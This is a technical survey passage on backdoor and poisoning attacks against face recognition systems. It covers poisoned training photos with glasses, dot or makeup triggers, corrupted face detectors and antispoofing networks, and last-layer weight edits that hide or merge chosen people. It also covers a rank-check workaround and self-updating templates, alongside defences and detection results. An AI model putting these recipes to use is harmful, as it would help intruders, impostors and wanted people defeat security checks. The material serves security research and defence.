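Le Roux and colleagues call this an all-to-one backdoor, because anyone who wears the trigger matches one enrolled identity. The poisoned extractor puts all faces with the trigger close together, but ordinary reference photos do not show the trigger, so an intruder would have no stored face to match. The attack therefore depends on an insider, an accomplice with a right to enter, who enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone with the same glasses can then pass as the insider, including people the attacker had not met when preparing the data.

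The insider takes a considerable risk, because their photo and name stay in the gallery and the log records each intrusion under that name. Staff can prevent the attack by asking people to take off glasses, masks and stickers for the reference photo, as passport offices do. This would not remove a trigger that looks like part of the face, or a faint pattern that the insider adds to a photo they upload themselves.

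The attacker might not need an insider if the target person is in both the training data and the gallery. This could happen at a company that trains the model on its own staff, which is the case Chen and colleagues had in mind. The trigger would then make the model map an intruder's face closer to the target's ordinary photos. The attacker would not have this opportunity with a vendor that trains on celebrities and sells to airports, unless someone in an airport's gallery was also in the training data.

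On a watchlist, the same backdoor could help someone avoid recognition. If the trigger moves a wanted man's embedding to the region of t, and so away from the embedding of his own reference photo, the system may fail to match him. This would not require an insider. Le Roux and colleagues tested only impersonation, so how often this kind of evasion would work is unknown. A large mask would also make him somewhat harder to recognize, without any poisoning.

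An insider may not need a backdoor. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack in which the insider enrols with a specially computed pattern on their face, without tampering with the model.

### How many photos the attack needs

A poison rate of 5% is hard for an attacker to achieve, so Le Roux and colleagues tested progressively lower rates on one extractor, MobileFaceNet, with the small square of random dots as the trigger. The training program took the photos in batches of 1,024 and adjusted the model after each batch. If β is the poison rate, a batch contains 1,024 × β altered photos on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − β)^1,024. The table lists both figures with the attack success rates, which varied slightly between the seven sets of test photos.

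| Poison rate | Altered photos per batch | Batches with none | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | almost 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 10 | almost 0% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.6% | 99.9% to 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 36% | 96.1% to 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 60% | 99.5% to 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.4% to 4.2% |

The attack works almost perfectly when as few as 0.05% of the training photos are altered, but almost never works at 0.01%. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, in which each batch of clean photos adjusts the model for ordinary faces and erodes a little of what it has learned about the trigger. At 0.05%, about one batch in every two or three contains at least one altered photo, which is often enough to reinforce the trigger. At 0.01%, only about one batch in ten does, and the model never learns the backdoor.

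Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the limit, but the attack does not need an altered photo in every batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, most batches have none and the attack still succeeds, so the backdoor evidently persists through short gaps between altered photos. The lowest rate that works is somewhere between 0.01% and 0.05%, a range that Le Roux and colleagues did not test. They also kept the batch size fixed. If forgetting is the cause, the limit should change with batch size, so a vendor cannot treat 0.05% as a safety threshold for its own training.

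This limit counts against the idea that a fixed number of altered photos is enough whatever the circumstances. The training set, MS1MV2, has about 5.8 million photos, so a rate of 0.01% means about 580 altered ones. That many failed here, while Chen and colleagues succeeded with 57. The trigger may account for part of the difference, because a few dots in the corner are much less conspicuous to a face model than sunglasses over the eyes. Souly and colleagues' result for language models may still hold for face matchers under some conditions, but it isn't safe to assume so. For an extractor trained like this one, a larger clean dataset and a cap on the number of photos per person both seem to make the attack harder, the cap because all the altered photos carry one name.

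### Master faces

An attacker would much prefer a trigger that matches people who enrolled normally, which Le Roux and colleagues call a master face backdoor. It needs no insider, and an attacker wearing a single pair of glasses could open any door that some employee can open. The researchers tried to plant one in two ways.

Using data alone, they added the trigger to random photos and shuffled the labels, so that the training set linked the trigger to many people at once. In the other version, they left the labels correct and added a term to the loss:

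L = L_face + λ · (1/nm) · Σ ‖e_i − e_j‖²

Here e_i is the embedding of one of n clean photos, e_j is the embedding of one of m photos with the trigger, and λ is the weight of the extra term. The term trains the model to move the embeddings of faces with the trigger closer to everybody else's. Like Voth and colleagues' method, this method requires the attacker to control the training program.

Neither version of the attack succeeded often. The highest success rate was 15.2%, for one extractor design on one set of test photos, and none of the other four designs exceeded 6.3%. Le Roux and colleagues report that the highest rates came from the models that had learned their ordinary task least well.

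A simplified calculation shows why the attack is so difficult. Many systems measure how close two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Suppose the gallery contains k people whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other. By a rule of geometry that generalises Pythagoras, the squares of any face's cosines with those k embeddings add up to at most 1. If the face is to match all k people, each cosine must reach some threshold τ, so

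k × τ² ≤ 1

If the embeddings of different people were exactly at right angles, a master face could match at most 11 people at a similarity threshold of 0.3, or about 1% of a gallery of 1,000. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, so the true limit is looser, but a well-trained extractor spreads them out enough that no single point can be close to many of them. A badly trained extractor leaves them crowded together, which would explain where the highest rates came from.

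The failed models could still be useful to an attacker. When Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on both faces, as in an all-to-one attack, the extractors with shuffled labels matched them 95.5% to 100% of the time. Training pulls faces with the trigger towards every identity, so their embeddings probably all end up near the same point in the middle.

The altered photos therefore do not have to share a label, which would suit someone who buys expired domains from a face dataset and cannot change the names. A defence that searches for one suspicious name might also find nothing, since the altered photos are spread over many names. But so far the result holds only for a poison rate of 5%, about eight times the largest share that Carlini and colleagues could have bought for $1,000 in any of their three face datasets.

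### Makeup, eyebrows and correct labels

Coloured dots and purple sunglasses are easy to spot, both in the training set and at the door. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a style of makeup that a program transfers from one face to another. The makeup follows the shape of each face, so the altered pixels differ between photos and the model has to learn the makeup style instead of a fixed pattern. The attacker designs the makeup by querying the target model, without needing to see its parameters. Sun and colleagues report that the attack remained effective, left ordinary performance intact and got past existing defences. *Backdoors hidden in facial features* uses triggers shaped like eyebrows or a beard, for checkpoints where people have to remove accessories.

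In clean-label poisoning, every photo is labelled with the correct name, so checking the names doesn't reveal the attack. The attacker might volunteer for a vendor's photo sessions and wear the same glasses in some of the pictures as a trigger. But correct labels also make the trigger harder to learn, because the model can recognise the volunteer by his face and gains little from using the glasses.

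Le Roux and colleagues' results support this. They altered 30% of the photos, presumably only the target person's, since one person's photos couldn't make up 30% of a set with thousands of people. The small square of dots, which had worked perfectly with wrong labels, had a success rate below 14% for every extractor. The faint wave over the whole face succeeded between 6% and 84% of the time, depending on the extractor and the test photos. Only a large patterned mask reached 100%, on the one extractor they tried it with. A mask hides much of the face, so the model probably had to rely on the pattern to recognise the target.

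Poisoning attacks that leave the labels correct can succeed more often when the attacker chooses carefully which photos to alter. *Wicked Oddities* showed this for an attacker who supplies only pictures of the target person and knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training set.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) used real objects as triggers while keeping the labels correct, in face recognition and animal classification. Earlier studies of attacks with real objects had relied on wrong labels, except for one that described its experiments in too little detail to show how well the attack would work in practice.

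## How one corrupted component affects a whole face recognition system

A backdoored feature extractor can match almost any two people who wear the trigger, but only if their faces reach the extractor. In a complete system, detection, alignment and antispoofing come first, and any of them could spoil the trigger or reject the person wearing it. But the detector and the antispoofing network are also trained on data, so an attacker could corrupt one of them instead.

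### Corrupting the face detector

One of the two attacks described in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) makes a detector find a face where there is none. The attacker pastes a small patterned square into some of the training photos and labels each square as a face, with a bounding box that fits it exactly and five landmarks spaced evenly inside. In use, the system crops out the square and passes it on as a face. If two people hold up the same square, the later stages receive two almost identical images, and the matcher can accept the two people as the same person even though the feature extractor is clean.

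The other attack leaves the bounding box in place and moves the landmarks. The attacker puts the trigger on real faces and rotates the annotated positions of the eyes, nose and mouth corners by 30 degrees. After training, the detector outputs rotated positions for any face with the trigger, so the alignment step tilts an upright face. Few such tilted faces appear in the training data for the antispoofing network and the extractor.

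Both attacks work well on a detector alone. The best backdoors succeeded 99.5% of the time for invented faces and 99.6% for shifted landmarks. The test for landmarks is lenient, because an attack counts as a success whenever the predicted landmarks are closer to the false positions than to the true ones. It is also harder to train a detector to shift landmarks. At a poison rate of 1%, only one landmark backdoor worked at all, with a success rate of 58.1%, while some invented-face backdoors still worked well. At a poison rate of 10%, a variant that swapped the left eye with the left corner of the mouth succeeded 78.1% of the time.

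### Corrupting the antispoofing check

An antispoofing network sorts faces into live and fake, so ordinary poison-label poisoning suits it well. In their study of complete systems, Le Roux and colleagues added a trigger to pictures of fakes and relabelled them "live". They tried four triggers on two network designs, and at least 99.9% of the fakes with the trigger then passed as live. An attacker could use this backdoor by holding up a photo of an employee with the trigger on it. The attack needs no insider, because the employee has enrolled normally, but the extractor must recognise the employee despite the trigger.

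Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) checked this condition in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*. Their antispoofing network analyses video, so it can also use blinking and head movements. The trigger is a flicker in the blue part of the picture, to which the human eye is least sensitive. In the altered training videos, every second frame has 14% less blue. The researchers altered only live videos and kept their labels correct. A 2019 attack that made the overall brightness flicker needed either wrong labels or a very visible flicker in more than half of the live videos.

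The training set had 410 live videos and 1,200 replayed ones, showing 15 people. When the researchers altered a random 30% of the live videos, about 5% of replays with a strong flicker passed as live. When they instead altered the live videos that were hardest for a similar network to classify, 79% passed. Adding a little noise to those videos to hide the usual signs of liveness raised this to 99%. The network learns the trigger mainly when it has few other cues to use, as with the patterned mask in clean-label attacks on extractors. The strongest version of the attack reduced accuracy on ordinary videos from about 99% to 97%.

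A separate face recognition model still identified the right person in every picture with the flicker, but the test was easy because the pictures came from the same videos as the model's training data. Guo and colleagues added the flicker by editing files. They suggest that an attacker could produce it with lighting, but they did not test this with a camera.

In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) use a particular fake, such as one person's face on a screen, as the trigger. A neural network blends features of this fake into training photos of live faces, which keep their correct label and look almost unchanged. After training, the antispoofing network should accept that fake as live. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against two antispoofing methods on SiW, a public dataset with 165 people, but only 43% of the time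 on OULU-NPU, which has 55 people.

These results required high injection rates: 50% and 60% on SiW and 80% on OULU-NPU. An attacker who supplies the whole dataset could poison that much of it, but one who buys a few expired domains could not. In one of the two perfect attacks, the network's ordinary error rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a careful owner might notice, while in the other it fell slightly. Iwamatsu and colleagues used only one trigger picture per dataset, so a different picture might work better or worse.

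Deepfake detectors, which check for computer-generated faces, have a similar weakness. *Where the Devil Hides* (Yuan, 2025) reports a high success rate for attacks that use invisible triggers.

### Twenty complete systems

Le Roux and colleagues assembled 20 complete systems from every combination of two detectors, two antispoofing networks and five extractors. They tested 15 attack scenarios, each pairing an attack with a trigger, and corrupted only one model at a time. One scenario used no backdoor, only a mask computed to fool clean extractors.

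The researchers trained the detectors on WIDER-Face, the antispoofing networks on CelebA-Spoof and the extractors on MS1MV2, all public datasets. For the final test, they selected 2,048 live and 2,048 fake pictures of 256 people from CelebA-Spoof and edited the triggers into them before running the detector. They used the fake pictures when the antispoofing network was the corrupted model and the live pictures otherwise. Each set gives about 2.09 million pairs of pictures showing different people.

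Their measure of success is the survival rate, the share of attempts in which an attack gets through every stage:

survival rate = detection rate × rate of passing as live × rate of matching

Each rate covers only the faces that got through the stages before it, so multiplying them does not assume that the stages are independent. The detection rate is strictly an average precision, a standard score for detectors that also takes false detections into account. When a corrupted detector shifts the landmarks of faces covered in a faint wave pattern, the calculation for one of the 20 systems is

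0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 ≈ 0.934

and the attack survives 93.4% of the time. When the same system has a clean detector and a corrupted extractor, with a small square of coloured dots as the trigger, the calculation is

0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 ≈ 0.198

and the attack survives only 19.8% of the time. The table gives more results for this system, which uses an antispoofing network called AENet and the extractor MobileFaceNet. The last column shows the survival rate with the other antispoofing network, MobileNetV2, in place of AENet.

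| Corrupted model | Trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Blue square | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Detector (invented face) | Wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Detector (invented face) | Noise square | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% | 1.9% |
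| Antispoofing | Wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Antispoofing | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Antispoofing | Dots | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Extractor | Wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Extractor | Dots | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 20.8% |

The published tables mislabel a column. They list AENet's "false rejection rate" on ordinary live faces as 96.0%, which would make the system useless. The team's paper on face detectors gives 4.0% for the same quantity, and its other entries differ from those in the later tables in the same way, so 96.0% must be the share of live faces that AENet accepts. The survival rates do not depend on this column.

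The survival rate also includes detection and antispoofing only once per attack, although an all-to-one backdoor requires two faces to pass, the insider's at enrolment and the intruder's at the door. If each person had one attempt and antispoofing checked both, the chance of success with the dots would be about (0.990 × 0.205)² × 0.978, or 4%. With the shifted landmarks, it would be about 89%. In practice, the insider could probably try several times, and some operators may not check for liveness at enrolment.

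### Antispoofing as a bottleneck

The dots fail because of antispoofing. AENet, the antispoofing model, rejected four out of five live people with the dots before their images reached the corrupted extractor, which matched 97.8% of the pairs it received. Nobody trained AENet to detect triggers, but it may classify a square of random dots on a face as a flaw in a print or a screen. The attack's survival rate was between 17.7% and 20.8% in all 20 systems, whichever extractor the attacker had corrupted.

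Attacking an earlier stage can avoid this obstacle, because a corrupted detector changes the pictures that every later model receives. AENet accepted 79.4% of upright faces with the wave but 97.6% of crooked ones. The clean extractor then matched nearly all of the crooked faces to each other. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that such faces don't fit the facial geometry that both networks learned in training.

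However, this success depends almost entirely on the antispoofing network. The survival rate for shifted landmarks with the wave was between 81.7% and 93.9% in the ten systems with AENet, but between 0.7% and 1.6% in the ten with MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2 is stricter in general and rejects 14.6% of ordinary live faces, but that cannot explain the gap, since it accepted 75.2% of upright faces with the wave. Neither network had learned to handle crooked faces, and they happened to classify them in opposite ways. An attacker who didn't know which network the system used could not rely on this backdoor.

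Cases where the detector reports a face that isn't there are better evidence that a corrupted detector is dangerous. With the wave pattern as the trigger, these false faces got through all 20 systems between 68.3% and 84.1% of the time. The gallery picture would then show a patterned square instead of a face, so anyone who looked at it would notice the problem.

### How much of this is due to the backdoor

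When only the antispoofing network was corrupt, the clean MobileFaceNet extractor matched 89.6% of pairs of different people with the wave on their faces. The pattern apparently obscures much of what distinguishes one person from another, so a system with no corrupted model might also accept many of these pairs. Le Roux and colleagues did not report that test, but multiplying their figures gives a rough estimate of 67% (0.942 × 0.794 × 0.896). With the extractor corrupted, the survival rate was only slightly higher, at 71.3%.

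The choice of extractor makes a large difference. A clean IRSE50, the most accurate of the five on ordinary faces, matched only 21.0% of the upright pairs with the wave, but 97.1% when a corrupted detector had made the faces crooked. In this case, the backdoor caused most of the matches.

The matching thresholds also seem to have been too loose. A small square of dots should hardly affect a clean extractor, yet MobileFaceNet matched 2.9% of pairs of different people with the square (about 1 in 34). A passport gate with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would need a much stricter threshold, which would probably reduce the survival rates of attacks that rely on errors by a clean extractor. Attacks that use invented faces should be less affected, because the two pictures being compared are nearly the same.

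For attacks on antispoofing, however, the survival rate may understate the danger. It measures whether two different people match, while someone holding up a photo of an employee wants the system to recognise the employee. The dot attack survived 1.2% of the time because the clean extractor could still tell people apart. But 43.3% of fakes with the dots passed as live, and the same extractor would probably match many of them to the people they show.

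### Where tests of single models mislead

Several backdoors that worked well when components were tested alone usually failed in the complete system. One trigger, a pattern computed specially for the antispoofing network AENet, worked on 100% of fakes when the researchers tested that network alone. In the system in the table, only 7.0% of fakes with the pattern passed, probably because alignment damaged the pattern. A fainter version of the wave shifted the landmarks 87.3% of the time on the detector's own test photos, but it barely moved them in the complete system and survived only 7.8% of the time.

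The master face attempts with shuffled labels are another example. When both faces had dots, the MobileFaceNet extractor from that experiment matched 100% of pairs in isolation but only 2.4% in the complete system. The ordinary all-to-one backdoor used the same dots and lost little effectiveness under the same processing. Shuffling the labels therefore seems to make the backdoor more fragile, at least with small triggers.

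Some systems also check picture quality, for example whether a face is sharp enough for a passport. Le Roux and colleagues added such a check before antispoofing and tested it with three backdoored extractors. The survival rate fell from 71.3% to 29.8% for the wave but rose from 19.8% to 51.3% for the dots. The check did not stop the dots, since it accepted 90.3% of the faces that had them. However, the rise does not show that quality checks help attackers. A filter that only removes pictures cannot make more of them pass the next stage, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

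### Simple antispoofing and an insider

Le Roux and colleagues say that their simple antispoofing networks are one of the study's main limitations. Companies keep their best methods and datasets private, so the researchers used networks that classify single images as live or fake. Antispoofing decided the outcome of so many attacks that a better network could change the results considerably, in either direction. The test images also came from the same dataset as the training images, so images from a camera in a real building would differ more from what the networks were trained on.

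Most of the attacks also need an insider at enrolment. The study did not consider attackers who corrupt two models at once, for example an antispoofing network that accepts the dots and an extractor that matches them. Such an attacker could get past the bottleneck, but if the models came from different suppliers, the attacker would have to compromise both.

### Tests with a real camera

Physical triggers look different as the light and viewing angle change. Le Roux and colleagues printed the triggers for their detector backdoors on white paper and held them in front of a webcam. The attack that made the detector report a nonexistent face worked reliably, with a survival rate above 95% when the insider and the intruder used the same pattern. In the attack that moved facial landmarks, the landmarks flickered between their true and false positions, so the researchers did not calculate a survival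 rate.

For the extractor, they used a beige sticky note. They photographed it 20 times from different angles, edited these pictures into training photos and trained a MobileFaceNet extractor on them. The extractor then matched 100% of edited test pairs. They put it into a system with a clean detector and AENet, and photographed ten people holding the note in nine sessions over two days. When both pictures came from the same day, about 70% of attempts made it through the whole system. AENet must therefore have accepted most faces with the note, unlike those with the dots.

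When the two pictures came from different days, the survival rate dropped to about 20%, which the researchers attribute to changes in conditions such as lighting. This lower rate is more relevant to most buildings, because an insider usually enrols well before an intruder arrives. Both rates are imprecise. With just over 50 pairs per day, the margin of error around the 70% same-day rate would be about 13 percentage points even if the pairs were independent, which is unlikely because they all came from the same ten people.

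The attack also failed when a hand covered two or more of the note's sides, when someone crossed the note out with a pen or drew a large circle on it, and when squeezing it made the light fall unevenly. The extractor had apparently learned to respond to clean edges around a large beige area, so an intruder would have to hold the note flat and in full view of the camera.

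## Model edits that make a system fail on chosen people

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes a backdoor that makes a face matcher fail on almost any ordinary photo of a person the attacker has chosen. The person doesn't need to wear or carry a trigger, such as glasses or a sticky note, which a border officer could ask them to remove.

The attacker takes a feature extractor that someone else has trained, changes the numbers in its last layer with a short calculation, and passes the edited model on. NIST would class this as model poisoning rather than data poisoning. Inspecting the training data would reveal nothing, since the data is clean, but the result for the airport or police force that installs the model is the same as with poisoned data.

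The edit can hide one person or merge two. When the attacker hides a person, the system no longer matches different photos of that person, although it still matches each photo to an exact copy of itself. Zehavi and colleagues call this a shattered class. When the attacker merges two people, the system accepts a photo of either one as the other, an effect they call merged classes.

### Hiding a person by removing one direction

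The matcher compares only the directions of two embeddings, and a well-trained extractor places the embeddings of different people almost at right angles. The attack removes one direction from the embedding space, as a shadow loses an object's height when the sun is directly overhead.

Suppose each embedding has three numbers instead of 512, and three photos of Anna give (0.1, 0, 0.995), (−0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0, 0.1, 0.995), which all point almost straight up. Any two of them have a cosine of at least 0.98, so they match at a threshold of, say, 0.7. The attacker then removes the vertical direction, which sets the third number to zero and leaves (0.1, 0, 0), (−0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0). The small differences between the photos now determine the whole direction of each embedding. The first two point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and the third is at right angles to both, so no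 two of Anna's photos match any more.

Two photos of Boris give (0.995, 0.1, 0) and (0.995, −0.1, 0). Both vectors have a height of 0, so the edit doesn't change them and their cosine stays at 0.98.

Most people are somewhere in between. If two photos of the same person both point at an angle φ above the horizontal, then

1 − c = cos²φ × (1 − c′)

where c is their cosine before the edit and c′ their cosine after it. For Anna, cos²φ is about 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 between her first two photos grows to 2, the largest possible. For a random person in 512 dimensions, cos²φ averages 511/512, because any single direction accounts for only 1/512 of an embedding's squared length on average. Two photos with a cosine of 0.7 would then drop to 0.6994. This is why the edit barely affects other people.

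Zehavi and colleagues also tried the edit on a small model that turns each image of a handwritten digit into three numbers. Removing the direction of one digit scattered that digit's images all around a circle, while the other nine digits stayed reasonably well grouped.

### Merging two people

To merge Anna and Boris, the attacker removes the direction in which they differ. If Anna is at (1, 0, 0) and Boris is at (0, 1, 0), that direction is (1, −1, 0), and removing it moves both to (0.5, 0.5, 0). A third person at (0, 0, 1) does not move.

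The merged group is more spread out than either person's photos were. Anna and Boris were each at 45 degrees to the removed direction, so cos²φ is one half and the gaps double. Two photos of Anna with a cosine of 0.7 now have a cosine of 0.4, and some comparisons between Anna and Boris fall below the threshold too. Zehavi and colleagues compensate by stretching the space along the direction the two people now share, which narrows the group again. More stretching produces more matches between them but distorts everyone else's embeddings more.

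Neither edit adds anything to the model. The last layer of a feature extractor usually just multiplies its input by a matrix, a table of numbers. Removing a direction is also a matrix multiplication, so the two can be combined into a single matrix of the original size.

### Results on celebrities

Zehavi and colleagues tested the edits on FaceNet, a popular face matcher from 2015. They calculated each edit from nine tenths of their photos of a celebrity, measured the attack success rate on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with new random splits. They measured ordinary accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people.

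When Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities one at a time, the model failed to match two photos of the same celebrity in 97.02% to 98.31% of comparisons. Merging Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson worked in 98.47% of comparisons, and merging three other pairs who look very different, including Rihanna and Jeff Bezos, worked almost as often. Random pairs averaged 94.82%, so looking different did not make two people harder to merge. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems* (2023) quotes an older figure of 91.51% for Freeman and Johansson, from the first version of the paper, which Zehavi and colleagues revised in June 2024.

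The clean model classified 99.35% of the LFW pairs correctly. In most experiments, a single edit lowered accuracy on other people by less than 0.05 percentage points, and the largest drop was 0.19 points. Hiding all ten celebrities in one model reduced accuracy to 98.87% and lowered each edit's success rate by at most 1.01 points. Several attackers could therefore edit the same model one after another without knowing about each other.

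An attacker cannot repeat these edits indefinitely, because each one removes another direction from the model's feature space. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, a paper on work in progress, found that merging 40 pairs of people in one FaceNet model lowered accuracy on other people from 99.8% to 89.8%. Hiding 40 people lowered it by only about 3 percentage points.

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, searched for changes to a face recognition model's parameters that would let an impostor pass as a chosen victim. Zehavi and colleagues later put the attack's average success rate at only about 37%.

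How well the newer edits work depends on the matching threshold. Many of the different people that LFW pairs up look nothing alike, so a fairly loose threshold gives good results. A harder test called SLLFW uses the same photos but pairs people who look similar, which forces a stricter threshold. Zehavi and colleagues ran both tests on two copies of FaceNet, trained on different sets of photos:

| Training photos | Test | Accuracy of clean model | Hiding succeeds | Merging succeeds |
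|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 99.53% | 67.52% |

A stricter threshold makes every match harder, which helps someone trying to avoid recognition and hinders an impostor. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the fewest errors on these tests. A passport gate would probably use a stricter threshold than the one for LFW, so merging would succeed there less than 94.82% of the time.

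### Finding the edit

The plain edit lowers the rank of the last layer's matrix, which is the number of directions in which the layer's outputs can vary. Training is noisy enough that an ordinary last layer has the full rank of 512, but an edited one has a rank of 511. Zehavi and colleagues point out that a defender can calculate the rank. This check doesn't require photos of the hidden person or a guess about who it might be.

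Zehavi and colleagues also describe a way around a check of the last layer's rank. This layer usually receives many more numbers than it outputs, so it discards some of the information in its input. An attacker can fill the empty direction with some of this discarded information, unrelated to the target. The rank returns to normal, but the information that identified the hidden person is still missing. They support this with a mathematical argument, and their reported success rates appear to be for the plain edit, without this workaround.

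Khan and colleagues look for the edit's effect instead. The attack changes only the last layer, and in FaceNet an earlier layer can already separate pairs of the same person from pairs of different people with 99% accuracy. Their program compares two faces at that earlier layer and again at the final output, and raises an alarm if the results strongly disagree. To set it up, a defender needs 64 photo pairs of the same person and 64 of different people, but no clean copy of the model.

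The researchers tested the program on 1,000 models with one merged pair each. It caught 95.6% of the affected comparisons while falsely flagging 1 in 1,000 ordinary ones. On another 1,000 models with four hidden people each, it caught 92.0% at the same false alarm rate. Hidden people are harder to catch because the edit scatters their photos at random, and some pairs do not move far enough apart to cause a clear disagreement. An attacker who also altered the earlier layers might escape the program.

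A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be tolerable at a passport gate, but not for a watchlist of 10,000 people, where the program would have to check 10,000 apparent non-matches for every passer-by to find a hidden person. Even the lowest false alarm rate that Khan and colleagues report, 16 per million comparisons for merged pairs, would mean about one false alarm for every six passers-by.

### A weak defence in leading models

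Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* that the embeddings of several leading pretrained models lie close to a flat region with fewer dimensions than the full space and hardly vary in the other directions. This makes both hiding and merging less effective, because the attack's geometry relies on embeddings spreading out over all the available dimensions.

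A likely reason is that a hidden person's photos have fewer dimensions to scatter across. Two random directions in k dimensions typically have a cosine of around ±1/√k. Its size is about 0.04 with 512 dimensions but 0.14 if the embeddings really use only 50, so more of the hidden person's photos would still match by chance. The removed direction would also make up a larger share of everybody else's embeddings, 1/50 on average instead of 1/512, so the edit would reduce ordinary accuracy more.

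But Bowditch and colleagues call the property a weak defence, because they also found a way for the attacker to overcome it. FaceNet's figures may overstate how well the original edit works on other models, but a buyer can't rely on this property for protection.

### What access the attacker needs

The attacker has to know the model's parameters and get the edited version into use. Schneier on Security calls the attack "weird" partly because it assumes access to the system's internals. Public model sites make this easier because an attacker can upload an edited copy as a fine-tuned version of the original. Developers often fine-tune only the last layer, so a change there looks normal. Khan and colleagues note that comparing the file's hash with the original's would not help, because a fine-tuned file is expected to differ.

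Besides the ability to change the model's weights, the attacker needs only photos of the target. Zehavi and colleagues assumed the attacker had no access to the training data, the gallery or the matching threshold, and calculating the edit takes almost no time. A wanted man could supply the photos himself, and the edit would then hide him from every system that used the model.

Some people already have the necessary access. One reader of Schneier's post suggested that an intelligence agency might use the attack to keep its undercover officers from appearing in police investigations.

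### Watchlists and passport checks

A hidden person can walk past a watchlist camera with his face in full view. Cameras used to follow an unknown person from street to street would also lose him. Zehavi and colleagues tested only the extractor, but the earlier stages of a complete system should process his face normally, since it carries no trigger that antispoofing could reject.

Police can test for this edit because they know who is on their watchlist. If they have two different photos of each wanted person, they can check whether the system matches the two photos. A clean model rarely misses such a match, while an edited model would almost always miss it for a person it was edited to hide. The photos have to be different because a photo would match itself even after the edit.

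At a passport gate, hiding a person from the system would only send them to the staffed desk. Merging two people is more useful there because one can travel on the other's passport without wearing anything that an officer could ask them to remove. At a staff entrance, merging would also work without the insider that an all-to-one backdoor requires. The impersonated employee can enrol normally and know nothing about the attack, as long as the attacker can find enough photos of them.

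A person checking the passport would still notice Morgan Freeman travelling as Scarlett Johansson, so a careful attacker would merge two people who look alike. Khan and colleagues expect such pairs to be the hardest for their program to detect, because the earlier layer gives weaker evidence that they are different people.

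## Corrupting the stored faces instead of the model

A face matcher compares an embedding from the camera with one stored in the gallery, and it gives the wrong answer if either is wrong. An attacker can corrupt the stored embedding without changing the model that computes embeddings, so tests of that model find no fault. Reinstalling the model doesn't help if it recomputes the stored embedding from the same false reference photo.

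A backdoored extractor can fail for every customer who installs it, while a false reference face affects only one person's record in one gallery. That is still enough for an intruder who wants to get through one door. Replacing a wanted man's photo on a watchlist with a stranger's would let the man pass and get the stranger stopped.

### Reference faces that update themselves

People age, grow beards and buy new glasses, so some systems store several embeddings per person, together called a template, and add another after a successful login. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which could add a new image after accepting a face, or after rejecting one if the user promptly entered the right passcode. This saves people from enrolling again, but it also lets anyone the system accepts influence whom it accepts next.

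The attacker in the study has one photo of the victim and can stand in front of the victim's device several times, but cannot change any files on it. He wears glasses with a coloured pattern computed to move his embedding part of the way towards the victim's. If the result falls just inside the matching threshold, the system accepts him and adds the embedding to the template. This shifts the range of accepted faces a little towards his own, so the next pair of glasses can disguise him less. Eventually the system accepts him without glasses. It also still accepts the victim, so the victim has no reason to enrol again.

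The number of logins this takes depends on how the system uses the template. Suppose it compares each new face with the average c of n stored embeddings. Adding a new embedding x moves the average to

c′ = c + (x − c) / (n + 1)

The system accepts x only if it is within a distance δ of c, the average of the n stored embeddings, so one login can move the average by at most δ / (n + 1). With ten stored embeddings, that limit is δ/11 for the first login, δ/12 for the second, and less each time after that. The experiments used a threshold of 0.959 for the extractor FaceNet. If two strangers' embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, they are about 1.41 (√2) apart. The average would have to move about 0.46 for the system to accept one stranger as the other, which takes roughly seven logins even if each moves it as far as possible in the right direction.

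Other systems compare a new face with the nearest stored embedding. One false embedding halfway between the two strangers would be about 0.77 from each. FaceNet's threshold for this method was 0.901, so a single accepted login could be enough.

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim with three different extractors. They counted it as a success once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photos without glasses. The ranges cover the three extractors, and the attempts include those that the system rejected:

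| What the system compares a new face with | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the stored embeddings | 1% to 4% | 9% to 20% | 77% to 97% |
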